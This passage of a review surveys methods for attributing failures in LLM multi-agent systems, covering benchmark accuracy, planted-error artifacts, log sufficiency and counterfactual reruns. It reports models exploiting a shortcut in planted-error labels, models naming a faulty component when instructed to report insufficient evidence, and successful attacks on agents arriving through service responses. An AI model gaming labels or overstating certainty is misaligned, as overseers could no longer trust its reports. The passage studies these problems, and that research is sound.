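The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was to give GPT-4o the whole log at once, which was right in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the step where things went wrong was to show GPT-4o one step at a time, which was right in 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would find the right step in 11.6% of cases when averaged in the same way, so the logs barely helped the models locate the error.

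### Better models and better records

Results have improved only modestly since then. According to *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method with three newer models finds the exact step in 22 to 27% of the Who&When cases and comes within three steps in about 60%. In the original results, pooled over all 184 cases, GPT-4o found the exact step about 13% of the time without the correct answer to the task and 20% with it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compared was markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

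Reorganising the log can help explain a failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the points where agents handed work to one another or reused the same numbers and text. A language model then reads the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline. In four main tests, this method found the exact step at fault more often than any other method compared, but only by 1.8 to 3.3 points. It used 66 to 90% fewer tokens than the most accurate of the other methods.

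Adding missing information to the logs helps more. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not all of its input. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures, each with a description of the system and a structured record of every step that includes the agent's full input, output and tool logs. A language model that could search these records produced the following results.

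| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and system description | 66% | 30% |
| The same, plus rerunning from a suspected step | 67% | 33% |

Structured records therefore improve attribution, but the experiment removed information rather than comparing formats, so the benefit may come from the content alone. Even with all the information available, the model named the wrong step two times out of three. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, the model found 8% of errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. An early planning mistake may not produce a visible problem until much later.

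### When planted errors give themselves away

Some of the highest scores come from tests on artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, built by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails. Its 12,326 failures have much more reliable labels than reading the runs would give, because each error was inserted and its effect observed.

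But planting an error can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that considers each step in isolation, so it can't check whether one step contradicts another. It still found 95 to 100% of the planted errors in the two systems that record the agents' reasoning. In one of these systems, which plays text games, the reasoning stops after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

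Language models trained on those labels scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, but they had learned to spot where the reasoning stopped instead of how to find a mistake. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores dropped by 31 to 99 points, while the scores of three models without this training dropped by at most 9.

A different dataset mixes planted and natural failures. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% on the whole dataset, which doesn't show how little the classifier would help a developer with real failures. The dataset has only 55 natural failures, so the 54.5% is a rough estimate.

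### Why a complete log does not identify a cause

A log can show that an agent failed without containing enough information to find the cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulates workflows in which one component selects a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so later components follow it correctly and update the wrong record, and only a final check reveals the problem. With the full log, the best of five models identified the faulty step in 97.2% of cases. With only the fields that common monitoring standards cover, all five still detected nearly every failure, but none identified the faulty step in more than 0.5% of cases. They nearly always identified the update as the faulty step, when it was a symptom of the earlier selection error.

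Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs with faults in different components but identical visible records. The only correct answer about which component failed is that the evidence is insufficient, and the instructions told the models to say so in such cases. On the more detailed records, Claude Opus 5 still blamed a specific component 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4%, GPT-5.5 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max 100%. Asking the models to rule out alternatives first lowered the rate for the first three and made no difference for the other two.

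Adding fields to the log solves this particular problem. But even a detailed log describes only one run, and the claim that step 12 caused the failure is about what would have happened if step 12 had gone differently. Reading the log can suggest the answer but can't establish it. When given full records of 218 of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected, the same five models found the labelled step in only 10 to 24% of cases.

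When an agent fails, it is easy to suspect the unusual steps, and some tools search for them automatically. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which presents one such tool, acknowledges that its scores measure departures from normal runs rather than causal responsibility. Such scores can therefore flag a harmless step that looks abnormal and miss a fatal mistake that looks routine.

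Patterns across many logs can also mislead. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that 84.9% of successful attacks on agents came through responses from online services. This figure mainly reflects how the benchmark was built, because 84.6% of the labelled test tasks used that channel, so it is weak evidence that agents trust services too much.

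Sometimes no single step caused the failure. *VERSE* (2026) inserted faults into successful runs and replayed them. Two faults together made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault alone. If a run succeeds with either fault alone but fails with both, correcting either one prevents the failure, and calling the earlier one the cause is a convention.

Benchmarks also use different conventions for labelling the error responsible for a failure. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3, and a checking agent misses it at step 5. Zhang and colleagues would label step 3, because they choose the earliest error whose correction saves the run. Chen and colleagues label the point at which failure becomes inevitable, so they would blame the checker at step 5. The two labels reflect different views of who was responsible, even though the log and the facts about what would have happened are the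 same.

### Running the alternative

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should test the claim with a rerun, or use a method that others have validated with reruns. The investigator restores the system to a point in the middle of the run, changes only the suspected element and lets the agent continue. Several recent methods do something similar. REFLECT, for example, inserts a repair message at the suspected step and compares the result with a placebo message and with a repair at the wrong step. The NeSy-CSA experiments lack controls of this kind.

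A restored system can behave differently from the original if its saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued each one using a fixed script instead of a language model. Five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the position of the random number generator. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

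An investigator who had changed step 12 in such a system might have thought the change caused a difference that came from the random numbers. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking the final result, which never changed in this experiment.

A language model's output can vary between runs, so one rerun is not enough. If the corrected run succeeds in seven attempts out of ten and the uncorrected one in five, the original failure was partly bad luck, and the evidence that step 12 caused it is weak. The investigator also has to decide what to restore. If the agent deleted a file at step 12, removing the deletion from the history doesn't bring the file back. To measure the deletion's full effect, the investigator has to start the rerun from a point before it.

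In practice, rerunning still helps only modestly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, it improved the identification of steps by 3 percentage points, or about seven cases out of 220. The labels may be part of the reason. They came from experts who had read the logs, and the experts' initial agreement on steps was moderate (0.64, where 1 is perfect), so a correct result from a rerun could be counted as a mistake.

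### Using attributions that may be wrong

The fault may also lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews research and practice and finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. For example, a faulty test can reject correct work. Blaming an agent's decision makes sense only after ruling out such problems.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service system in which an outside language model investigates each confirmed failure. This model separates errors by the company's own model from defects in the company's tools, written procedures and surrounding software. People repair the defects. For the company model's errors, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, constructs a better decision and uses it for training. Over five rounds, the share of conversations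 with confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%.

That is a good practical result, but it doesn't show how many of the attributions were right, because training on a better decision could help even if an earlier decision had caused the failure. The reported ablations vary how the model learns from the repairs, not how the system finds the error.

Rough attributions can also be useful in aggregate. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each method attributed failures to each agent in Magentic-One. All three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but they identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, as the experts did. A developer could reasonably start with that agent and rerun a few of its failures with the suspected step corrected before changing anything.
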